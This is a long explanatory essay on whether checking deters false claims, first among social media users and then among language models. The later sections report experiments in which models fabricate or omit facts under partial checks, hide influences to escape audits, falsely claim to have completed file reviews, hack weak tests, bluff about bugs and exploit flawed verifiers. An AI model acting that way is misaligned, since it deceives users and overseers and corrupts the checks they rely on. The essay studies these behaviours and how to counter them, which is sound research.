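In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. The comparison group was similar posts on which volunteers had proposed a note that X never displayed. They used a language model to classify the accounts' other posts as misleading or not. The table shows the estimated effects of an account's first note and counts only posts that users wrote themselves.

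| Accounts | Type of post | Change after a note | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any | −0.1% | −2.7% to +2.6% |
| All | Misleading | +3.8% | −0.7% to +8.4% |
| Most misleading quarter | Any | +10.2% | +3.6% to +17.2% |
| Most misleading quarter | Misleading | +8.3% | +0.9% to +16.2% |
| Most misleading quarter | Misleading, and political or highly toxic | +4.3% | −3.8% to +12.9% |
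| Most misleading quarter | Misleading, but neither | +11.9% | +3.3% to +21.1% |

The result for all accounts is fairly strong evidence that receiving a note doesn't deter people from posting misleading claims. The interval for misleading posts extends only to a fall of less than 1 percent, whereas a published fact-check in Italy seems to have cut politicians' false claims by about half. The estimate for notes covers only the four days before and after a note, but any deterrent effect should be strongest soon after the note appears.

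Chuai and colleagues also found no significant change in how much authors posted after a second, third, fourth, fifth or later note. Mattozzi and colleagues thought that Italian politicians responded because each further bad verdict would hurt them more. There was no similar response in the amount people posted on X, even though about one account in seven got another note within four weeks of its first. The notes also did some harm, since each later post drew fewer reposts and replies in the first week, but apparently not enough to change what people wrote.

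The increase among the most misleading quarter of accounts is less certain. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the 8.3 percent rise in misleading posts is no longer significant, but the rise in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic still is. Volunteers pay a lot of attention to politics, so these users may have switched to false claims on subjects where they were less likely to get a note, which the health minister can't do. But most posts weren't very toxic anyway, and the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Misleading posts did not become a larger share of what these accounts wrote, so the simplest description is that they posted more of everything.

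Chuai and colleagues counted posts that expressed an opinion with high confidence and found no significant change. Such posts should have become rarer if users had started to hedge, though the study did not measure vagueness directly.

Earlier work was more hopeful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that some studies found users posted less often after receiving a note and that their posts showed more signs of careful thought. The drop in posting may be partly due to timing. Users have to post to get a note, so notes tend to arrive in active periods, and a quieter spell afterwards is to be expected. The comparison accounts in Chuai and colleagues' study show the same pattern. The review also cites a 2023 finding that users with small followings often gain followers after a note, so receiving one may even benefit them.

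Both groups in Chuai and colleagues' study posted on a site where anyone might get a note. As in the Italian experiment, comparing the groups would not detect any extra care that all users took because they might get a note.

### Professional checks on Facebook

On Facebook, professional checks seem to have changed what users shared later. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) worked with the French news agency AFP, which checked stories for Facebook's owner, Meta. For 18 months, one researcher attended the daily meetings where AFP's staff proposed stories to check. The team could then compare the stories AFP checked with similar ones it considered but did not check, which deals with much of the selection problem. A fact-check reduced a story's circulation by about 8 percent and more than doubled deletions of posts containing it. Users who had posted a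 checked story also became less likely to share misinformation later.

The comparison isn't perfect. According to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, AFP skipped some of the 944 stories because it had no time and others because it could find no definitive evidence. People who share stories that are hard to check may differ from those who share plain falsehoods.

Several differences might explain the contrast with X. AFP's verdicts came from professionals, and Cagé and colleagues studied the circulation of false stories, while Chuai and colleagues studied posts that users wrote themselves. The penalty seems the most important difference. Facebook put prominent labels on posts that checkers rated false and reduced their distribution, so users who cared about reaching an audience risked losing reach as well as being embarrassed. In the terms of the simple rule, this increased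 the loss from exposure, and users responded as the rule predicts. They may also have learned from the fact-checks what was false.

The added loss didn't restrain everyone. The Social Science Research Council's *New Report* describes 290 Facebook pages that Meta's partners had fact-checked at least 10 times each between 2020 and 2025. Meta had invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks to join a program that paid them for content, and some accounts collected as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their payments. Meta was therefore paying some of the people its fact-checkers were supposed to discourage. The researchers chose these pages because they had kept going, so the sample, like the 40 politicians who didn't care, can't show how many pages stopped after one or two checks.

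Deletions on Facebook are also hard to interpret. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, examined 2,053 debunking articles by Meta's partners in eight European and Latin American countries and found that about 30 percent of the debunked content had disappeared, but it was unclear whether Facebook or the users had removed it.

### After Meta ended its American program

In January 2025 Meta replaced its fact-checking program in the United States with Community Notes, while keeping the program elsewhere. Researchers can use this change to study deterrence because it lowered the chance of a check for American users of Facebook and Instagram at once. If the prospect of being checked had deterred these users, they should have posted more false claims afterwards.

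The chance of a visible correction seems to have fallen a long way. Indicator found that only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. The notes also differ in what they cover. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed Meta's notes in the 2026 midterms, the first nationwide American vote since the change, and found that amateurs behave differently from professional checkers.

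The evidence on what people then posted is much weaker. Indicator reports that viral hoaxes came back, but hoaxes can spread further without anyone writing more of them, because Facebook no longer limits their distribution. eNCA's *Rise in 'harmful content' since Meta policy rollbacks* describes a survey of about 7,000 users of Meta's platforms in which people reported seeing more harmful content. Those reports are impressions, and they cover hate speech as well as falsehoods. eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) covers a watchdog's finding that violent threats against members of Congress rose sharply on Facebook. Meta questioned that finding and said the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025, according to Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Threats and hate speech are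 not false claims, and Meta relaxed its rules on what people may say at about the same time as it dropped the fact-checkers.

A better study would compare how Americans' false claims changed after January 2025 with how users' false claims changed in countries where the program continued. It would have to count new posts separately from shares, because a change in distribution affects shares directly. It would also have to allow for the start of Trump's second term that month, which changed what Americans were arguing about. Meta has renewed many of its contracts with foreign fact-checkers only to the end of 2026, according to Indicator, and plans to expand Community Notes worldwide. If it ends the program in different countries at different times, researchers will be able to make the comparison several more times.

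## Language models as speakers facing a checker with a limited budget

A researcher can tell a language model how many checks the checker can make and what the penalty is for being caught in a false claim, and then record everything the model claims, which nobody can do with a politician. In the simplest experiments, researchers put the rules of checking in the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before it answers, and don't train the model any further.

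### A game with a few paid checks

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk, in which one model, the sender, describes a job applicant, a medical insurance claim or a used car to another, the receiver. The sender knows the true score, from 0 to 4, of each of 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver can verify half of them, such as an applicant's coding test or a car's service record, but not the rest, such as the applicant's teamwork or the car's reliability.

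The sender chooses which attributes to give a score for, and each of these claims reduces its reward. It also adds a short statement in the voice of the applicant, patient or seller. The receiver can then make a few checks, some of them unreliable, before estimating every attribute. Its reward rises with the accuracy of its estimates and falls with each check. The sender is rewarded for high estimates on some attributes and for correct estimates on others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that game, and the deductions for its claims still apply.

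In one game, Grok played a job applicant. It claimed the top score for job readiness and delivery speed, which the receiver couldn't check, and the bottom score for the completeness of its work evidence, which the receiver checked and confirmed.

The five models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. Each played as sender against all five as receivers. Each pairing played 90 games with 12 attributes and 90 with 24, for a total of 2,250 games at each attribute count.

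### What the senders left out and made up

Mahmud and colleagues scored each sender's messages for omission, fabrication and exaggeration, weighting each attribute by how much it matters to the sender. Omission is the total weight of the attributes the sender left out, whether or not they were unfavorable. Fabrication is the distance between the claimed and true scores on verifiable attributes. Exaggeration is the same distance on attributes the receiver can't verify. A low fabrication score can mean small lies, few lies or few claims of any kind, and none of the three measures is a percentage of false claims.

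| Sender | Omission, 12 attributes | Omission, 24 attributes | Exaggeration, 12 attributes | Exaggeration, 24 attributes | Fabrication, 12 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

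In the 12-attribute version, four of the five senders made false claims even about checkable attributes. Grok, Kimi and GPT-5-mini distorted the uncheckable attributes more than the checkable ones, as a speaker worried about exposure would. GPT-4.1-mini made almost no false claims and left out about half of what it could have said. It is the only one of the five that doesn't reason at length before answering, and it did very badly as a receiver, so it may have been honest because it failed to work out a strategy.

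GPT-4.1-mini's honesty slightly reduced its earnings. Over both versions, it earned 0.46 per game as a sender, while Grok and Kimi, which exaggerated most, earned 0.52. Gemini earned the least, 0.45, although it fabricated as much as Grok and Kimi in the 12-attribute version. Mahmud and colleagues attribute Gemini's low earnings to its passive style, since it left out a lot and argued unconvincingly for what it included.

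The receivers, however, hardly penalized omission, so silence was a fairly safe response to the threat of a check. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far below the average a receiver guessed when the sender had left an attribute out. With 12 attributes, this score ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. With 24, it was −0.01 for Kimi, 0.00 for Gemini and −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini, which means these receivers assumed roughly average values for the missing attributes. By Grossman's argument, they should have assumed the worst. But the game deducts something from the sender's payoff for every claim, which gives even a sender with good news a reason to stay silent, so assuming the average isn't necessarily naive.

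### From 12 attributes to 24

Average omission across the five senders rose from 0.28 with 12 attributes to 0.59 with 24. Changes in fabrication varied by sender. Kimi's score stayed at 0.20, Gemini's fell from 0.21 to 0.07, and GPT-4.1-mini's remained at zero. Because Kimi omitted far more while its total distortion of checkable facts stayed the same, the claims it did make were probably less accurate than before. According to Mahmud and colleagues, receivers also exposed Kimi's fabrications more often in the 24-attribute version, and Grok overtook Kimi as the best sender.

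Comparing the smaller and larger versions is a weak test of how the check probability affects claims, because that probability was among the things that changed least. The receiver could check an average of 3 of 6 verifiable attributes (50 percent) in the smaller version and 5.6 of 12 (47 percent) in the larger one. The chance that a given claim was checked may even have risen, because the senders made claims about a smaller share of the attributes.

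The gain from a single lie changed much more. The reward for persuasion is an average over all the attributes, so a lie about a typical one can add at most 1/12 to it in the smaller version and 1/24 in the larger. In both versions, a sender who is exposed loses the entire reward. A sender who would earn 0.6 without the lie therefore gains from it on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 12 percent with 12 attributes, or about 6.5 percent with 24. The simple rule would thus predict less fabrication in the larger version even at the same *p*. The larger version also has more complicated links between attributes, different claim costs and room for a longer statement, and a model may have more trouble keeping track of 24 attributes.

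Both cutoffs are well below the share of verifiable attributes that the receiver could check, so the amount the senders fabricated is a little surprising. They may have chosen to lie about attributes with unreliable checks, which carry no penalty, or guessed which checks the receiver would skip. Mahmud and colleagues suspect something like this of Grok, whose lies receivers caught far less often than Kimi's.

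### No verification, some verification and full verification

To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok (the sender) and GPT-5-mini (the receiver) play under two more sets of rules. One removed all checks and made claims free. The other showed the receiver the true value of every attribute the sender chose to disclose.

Without checks, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When everything it disclosed was verified, it largely stopped fabricating, but it omitted more and disclosed mainly favorable attributes. Grok replaced false claims with silence, which is substitution in the sense used for the Italian politicians. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under full verification, less accurate with a few paid checks, and least accurate with none.

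The comparison between no checks and a few checks is flawed because claims carry no deduction from the sender's payoff when there are no checks, which encourages the sender to make more of them, true and false. The comparison between a few checks and full verification is better, since claims carry a deduction in both. But full verification does more than raise *p*, because it removes any gain from a false claim and covers attributes that no check could reach in the ordinary game. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

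The prompt limits what these results can show about how models behave by default. It included the instruction that the sender "must engage in persuasive communication", an explanation of exactly which lies carry a penalty, and suggested excuses for omissions, such as privacy. A model that leaves things out is therefore partly following instructions. Most of the five models are also small or fast versions, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Every claim in MixTalk is a whole number, so a sender can withhold a claim or make a false one, but can be vague only in the short statement.

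### Avoiding a check by claiming less

A sender may also be able to lower *p* through what it reports. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told models which rule a checker would use to spend a fixed budget. Each model answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. To check a rating, the researchers changed that part three times and recorded how often the answer changed. The penalty was the square of the gap between the rating and the share of changes that altered the answer.

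Suppose a part of the question changes the answer half the time. When the checker tests that part, an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average, because three trials measure the effect only roughly, while a rating of 0 loses 0.333. If the checker picks parts at random, the honest rating is clearly better. But if it concentrates on the parts the model rates as important, a part rated 0 is not checked and loses nothing, so the model does best by reporting that nothing influenced it.

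Three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models followed these incentives almost perfectly when the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report. They mostly rated everything 0 when checks depended on the ratings, and mostly told the truth when checks were random. This was a weak test, however, because the models only had to choose the largest number from a list. They adapted much less when they had to work out the best report from a description of the rule, even though they were told that the checker would almost never test a part rated 0.

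Zhang and colleagues propose reserving some of the checks for parts chosen regardless of the ratings. In their simulation, an agent that acted only to maximize its reward hid 37 percent of the parts when the ratings determined every check. When a tenth of the budget was reserved for checks chosen without the ratings, the agent reported truthfully about 98 percent of the time.

Fact-checkers have a similar problem. They choose statements that stand out, so a politician can attract fewer checks by saying less. Random selection would help them less than it helps in this experiment, because a politician who says nothing about waiting lists has made no claim to test. In the experiment, a model has to rate every part of the question, so a checker can test a rating of zero and find it false.

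### Telling a model that someone is watching

No published experiment seems to vary only whether a model expects its factual claims to be checked. The closest is Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which measured whether models would disclose an influence on their answers. Mehta gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. A program then searched each model's written reasoning for any mention of the hint. For some questions, Mehta also told the model that its reasoning was "being monitored and logged for research purposes" and asked the model to make it accurate.

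The models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials without the notice and 21.8 percent of 1,911 trials with it (p = 0.38). An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. That excludes a large average effect, but the rate rose for some models and fell for others. For example, it rose from 7 to 15 percent for Claude Opus 4 and fell from 21 to 18 percent for Grok 4.

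Mehta also tried stronger warnings, with 220 trials of each.

| Wording of the notice | Trials in which models mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Reasoning is monitored and logged | 33.2% |
| A safety researcher will review it | 30.5% |
| Transparent answers get higher ratings | 37.3% |
| Hidden influences will be flagged | 39.1% |
| All of these together | 39.5% |

The largest difference, 6.3 points, could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Still, the order is what the models of deterrence would predict, with being watched alone having less effect than a stated consequence.

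A direct instruction to look for hints and report them worked far better, raising mentions to 100 percent in the main experiment. But models given this instruction also seemed to report hints in 68 percent of questions that had none. That figure is probably too high, because Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and would have counted even a statement that there were no hints as a report of one.

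These results concern omission rather than false claims, so they don't rule out that a warning could make a model more accurate. The ordinary notice also mentioned no penalty, and a politician who learned only that someone was recording a speech for research might not change it either.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) varied the chance of a check on specific claims from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4.1 played both a trader, who proposes a trade and reports its purpose and risk, and the risk manager who approves or rejects it. Fewer than 1 percent of the approved trades broke the limits at any audit rate, including zero, so there was almost no harmful misreporting for an audit to deter.

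Bańka and Chudziak nevertheless attribute the good behavior in their other tests to deterrence, but the payoffs make this doubtful. In one test, the trader gained 2 from an approval and lost 1 if an audit exposed a false report. Misreporting then has a positive expected reward unless the chance of exposure is at least two-thirds, and the audit rate was only 30 percent. Yet 0.4 percent of approved trades broke the limits, compared with 0.2 percent when the gain was 1 and the loss 2. A trader that only maximized reward should have misreported much more. GPT-4.1 was probably honest for some other reason, such as its earlier training.

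Enforcement affects promises unevenly as well. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) had models play a group game in which they announced how much they would contribute to a common fund. In some versions, a manager saw the actual contributions and could punish them. Without a manager, a Qwen model that could send public and private messages contributed in 62 percent of cases and broke 20 percent of its promises. With a manager, it contributed in 56 to 76 percent of cases and broke 13 to 33 percent of its promises, depending on how the manager was chosen, so the threat of punishment had no clear effect on this model. When punishment became anonymous, most of the six models broke more promises, though GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0 to 2.4 percent.

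Newer models still overclaim often enough that a warning could make a large difference. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. They compared each report with a log of what the model had read. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the model had skipped at least one file entirely. In 53 percent of those incomplete reviews, the model falsely claimed to have done a complete review. In 27 percent it didn't mention the gap, and in 20 percent it admitted it.

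Models differed greatly in how they reported skipped files. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it made a false claim 59 percent of the time and otherwise admitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim 10 percent of the time but didn't mention the gap in 66 percent of cases. The models weren't told that anyone would compare their reports with the logs. If they had been, any fall in false claims could have meant more admissions or more silence, and Smyth and colleagues' categories would show which.

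## Language models trained against a checker that sees only some claims

In MixTalk, a model could adapt to the checker only because the prompt described it. Training can change what a model claims even if the model has no information about the checker. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader (which may be a program, a person or another model) scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If false answers score worse on average, they become rarer.

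Deterrence depends on how likely a speaker thinks a check is, while the effect of training depends on how often checks actually happen and how they change the model's score. Trainers, unlike fact-checkers, can also choose the penalty for a false claim.

### Rare checks with large penalties

Suppose trainers want every false answer to lose *L* points on average, but can check only a random fraction *p* of answers. They can subtract *L*/*p* from each false answer they catch. The expected penalty is then *p* × *L*/*p* = *L*, the same as if they had checked every answer and subtracted *L* from each false one.

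However, the penalty varies much more than it does under full checking. Its average square is *p* × (*L*/*p*)² = *L*²/*p*, so its variance is *L*²/*p* − *L*², or *L*²(1 − *p*)/*p*. With *L* = 1 and *p* = 2 percent, the variance is 49, compared with zero under full checking. In a batch with 100 false answers, the trainers would catch two on average and subtract 50 points from each. But in about 13 percent of such batches, they would catch none and update the model as if all 100 answers were true.

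Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this trade-off. They trained a small Qwen model on scores from a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. They also audited a random share of the answers with two larger reward models. An audited answer received the larger models' score instead, minus a penalty if the original score had been much too high. As audits became rarer, the researchers raised the penalty to keep its expected value constant. Two other models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those it had given before this training.

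| Answers audited | Size of fine | Variance in the simple case, *L* = 1 | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 49 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 71.4% |

Auditing 2 percent of answers made the model exploit the less reliable scores less. The share of the reward gain that the better graders did not confirm fell from 41 to 20 percent. But the answers hardly improved. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to variance, because a few heavily penalized answers dominated each update. More frequent audits also gave the model more scores from the better graders to learn from. That seems to explain about a third of the improvement from auditing 5 percent of answers, since audits without a penalty raised the win rate to 68.0 percent.

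In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback in training on programming and arithmetic problems. Some answers hacked a weak test, meaning they passed it without solving the problem. A stronger check could expose these answers, but the researchers limited how many passing answers it could examine.

In the programming task, a passing answer earned 3.5 points, a well-formed failure earned 0.5, and an exposed hack lost 2.5. When a third of passing answers were checked at random, a hack still earned about 1.5 points on average, more than the 0.5 for a well-formed failure. Hacks made up 46 to 56 percent of answers late in training, compared with 53 percent without checks. The researchers had not raised the penalty to make up for the unchecked answers.

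In the arithmetic task, Li and colleagues did raise the penalty, and randomly checking 28 percent of passing answers cut hacking to below 1 percent in all three runs. But the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with a smaller penalty and better-targeted checks. Models trained with checks on every passing answer came within about two points of the targeted ones. Since full checking has the same average effect as the scaled random checks, Li and colleagues attribute the lower solve rate to randomness. In the simple case, the variance at 28 percent is only 2.6 times *L*², about a nineteenth of the variance at 2 percent.

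Their targeted checks started with the questions on which the fewest answers had passed. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question, so a hack gains most when the others fail. With the fixed penalty, this targeting nearly eliminated hacking in the programming task when the budget covered 20 percent of passing answers, but not when it covered 10 percent. At 10 percent, hacking fell to 0.04 percent when the researchers roughly tripled the effect of each check, but they tried this only once.

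Standard GRPO can also cancel a large penalty. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which one huge penalty also increases. In a group of eight answers, the exposed answer's normalized score cannot fall below about −2.5, however large the penalty. The other seven approach +0.35, including any false answers that the trainers missed. An arithmetic run with this division ended with 19 percent hacks, so trainers who use *L*/*p* need an algorithm that preserves the size of the penalty.

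### When guessing beats "I don't know"

Even checking every answer can encourage false claims if a wrong answer scores no worse than an admission of ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can earn 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a date. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

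Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *c* of being right then expects to score *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *c* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent.

When only some answers are checked, the penalty for a wrong answer that is caught must also make up for the wrong answers that nobody catches. If unchecked answers earn a point as though they were right, the necessary penalty is 1/(*p*(1 − *t*)) − 1, where *p* is the probability that an answer is checked and *t* is the confidence below which the model should abstain.

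| Confidence threshold *t* | Every answer checked | 20% checked | 2% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 75% | 3 | 19 | 199 |
| 90% | 9 | 49 | 499 |

Trainers can avoid these huge penalties by giving unchecked answers zero points. The expected score for answering is then *p* times what it would be under full checking, so the threshold for answering stays the same at any *p*. But if only 2 percent of answers are checked, the model learns nothing about accuracy from the other 98 percent. A politician's audience cannot give unchecked claims zero points in this way, because it reacts to a claim before anyone has checked it.

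A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to stop answering. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on school math problems, which it initially answered correctly about 70 percent of the time. The model kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it learned to say "I don't know" to at least 97 percent of test problems, including many it could have solved. The formula gives the best policy for a model that can tell which answers it is sure of, but training may instead teach the model to decline every question.

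Rewarding models for stating their confidence honestly could give them less reason to stay silent. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that right-or-wrong rewards often make models' confidence less accurate and increase false answers on other kinds of questions. The paper adds a Brier score to the reward, which penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and the result. A model that states 90 percent confidence loses 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. Adding this score improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results. Unlike a hedge such as "some experts believe", a stated probability is one that graders can check over many answers.

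### Claims the checker cannot test

No penalty can discourage a false claim that the checker can never test. As with the health minister's vague remark, whether the model makes the claim depends on how much reward it brings compared with an honest alternative.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied this by asking models whether a computer program was correct. When the program had a bug, a model could call it correct and receive *b* points without any check, or it could report the bug and give an input meant to make the program fail, which earned *r* points if the input worked. If a share *s* of its inputs work, the honest report earns *sr* points on average, so training should favor honesty when *sr* is greater than *b*. One model's inputs initially worked 73.5 percent of the time, so *r* had to be more than 1.36 times *b* for honesty to earn more.

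This rule predicted the results fairly well in seven settings, including two programming models and several versions of a logic task. When *sr* was above *b*, no run ended with the model bluffing almost every time. But a high reward for finding bugs also led models to report bugs in correct programs. When *sr* was three times *b*, the two programming models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training.

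The researchers also compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest reports at random, with the same initial average reward. When *sr* was below *b*, all nine lottery runs ended in almost constant bluffing, but honesty survived in five of the nine matched runs with the checker. The checker rewarded only reports with valid evidence, so the models got better at producing it, and *s* rose. The initial average reward therefore doesn't determine the outcome, because a checker can make the honest answer easier to give.

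Models that learned to bluff still seemed to distinguish true from false internally. Before a model was trained on the logic task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its activity. In ten models that later learned to bluff, this classifier still scored a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one 92 to 99 percent of the time.

Training on human approval can have a similar effect when people cannot check the model's claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to increase users' immediate satisfaction. In a shopping task, the model had information about products, and the user saw only their prices. When a product lacked the feature the user wanted, one model said the product had it 11.8 percent of the time before the training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, it said the product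 had it 20.9 percent of the time before the training and 84.5 percent afterwards.

Liang and colleagues also used a language model to count evasive or unsupported language. The table shows the increases they report after training.

| Type of language | Shopping | Other assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading truths | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Claims without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
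| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words, such as "many experts say" | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

People often disagree about what belongs in these categories, so the false statements about products are stronger evidence. The misleading truths also matter, because their estimated harm to shoppers' decisions nearly doubled after the training, while weasel words no longer did measurable harm. A checker who penalized only false statements would have missed the misleading truths.

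The raters in the study had no checker, and false claims and evasions increased together, so the study does not show that checking makes models evasive. Liang and colleagues also found that the models' internal estimates of what was true changed less than their statements did, much as with the bluffing models in the logic task.

The responses a model learns to give can depend on the preferences of a grader that cannot verify facts. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with two such graders, one built from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model. They then asked the trained models ordinary factual questions and questions about nonexistent studies, laws and companies.

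| Model | Grader | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | before training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen-based grader gave higher scores to confident details, while the Llama-based one gave them to answers that seemed diligent, such as advice on how to look something up. The Llama model trained with the second grader answered almost no factual questions, even though that grader would look successful if we counted only invented claims.

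### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

A checker that examines every factual claim in an answer can still favor short or irrelevant answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a program that extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and compares them with web search results. Their basic reward for accuracy is *F*/(*T* + 1), where *T* is the number of claims and *F* is the number supported by the search. An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.90, while an answer with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, scores 0.88. A model could therefore raise its score by dropping 36 supported claims to avoid five unsupported ones.

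To prevent this, they added two terms, making the full reward

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μB*.

The second term rewards detail. To discourage irrelevant answers, *B* is 1 if another model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* determine how much the detail term and *B* count. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and averaged the results over six sets of questions.

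| Reward during training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
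| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone did not make the model say less. The model made more supported claims and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, but some of the new claims had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes gave his profession and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this padding worse, while the reward for relevance largely fixed it.

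In an earlier stage of training, the researchers had the model imitate its own most accurate answers, and supported claims did fall, from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Choosing examples for accuracy can therefore favor brevity even when later training with the same checker does not.

These results are more encouraging than those from Italy, where politicians stopped making false claims without clearly making more true ones. But the program counts only verifiable claims, so a vague sentence adds to neither *F* nor *T*. Chen and colleagues did not report how many vague sentences the model wrote, so it could have become vaguer in some places while adding supported facts in others.

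### Checks a model can predict

The penalty *L*/*p* works on average only if every false answer faces the same chance of a check. Suppose trainers check 2 percent of answers but choose all of them from medical questions. A penalty of 50 may remove false medical claims, but false claims about history still go unpenalized. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the rule, because training lowers the score of false answers only on medical questions.

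Predictable audits can matter within a subject too. In one version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues audited every answer that the cheap grader scored much higher than a second grader did. After training, slightly more answers fell just below the audit cutoff than expected from a smooth distribution. The excess was 3.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under random audits, but the difference could be due to chance. The share of answers audited rose from the planned 5 percent to 8.2 percent, so the model did not escape audits overall.

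Targeting therefore has a benefit that may outweigh some evasion. The targeted audits had a win rate of 73.1 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for random audits of 5 percent of answers, but this difference could be due to chance. Per audit, the two methods worked about equally well.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Suppose a checker misses 20 percent of the false answers it examines and wrongly flags 10 percent of the true ones. If each flagged answer incurs a penalty *L*, false answers lose 0.8*L* on average and true ones lose 0.1*L*. Training still favors true answers over false ones, but a vague answer that the checker never flags has an advantage of 0.1*L* over a true claim, and that advantage grows as the penalty rises.

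A checker's consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied checkers that always give the wrong score to answers with a certain property. Depending on the error, training slowed, plateaued or collapsed.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small model to replace a series of digits according to some rules, but the checker read only the last two. The prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier ones were wrong. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

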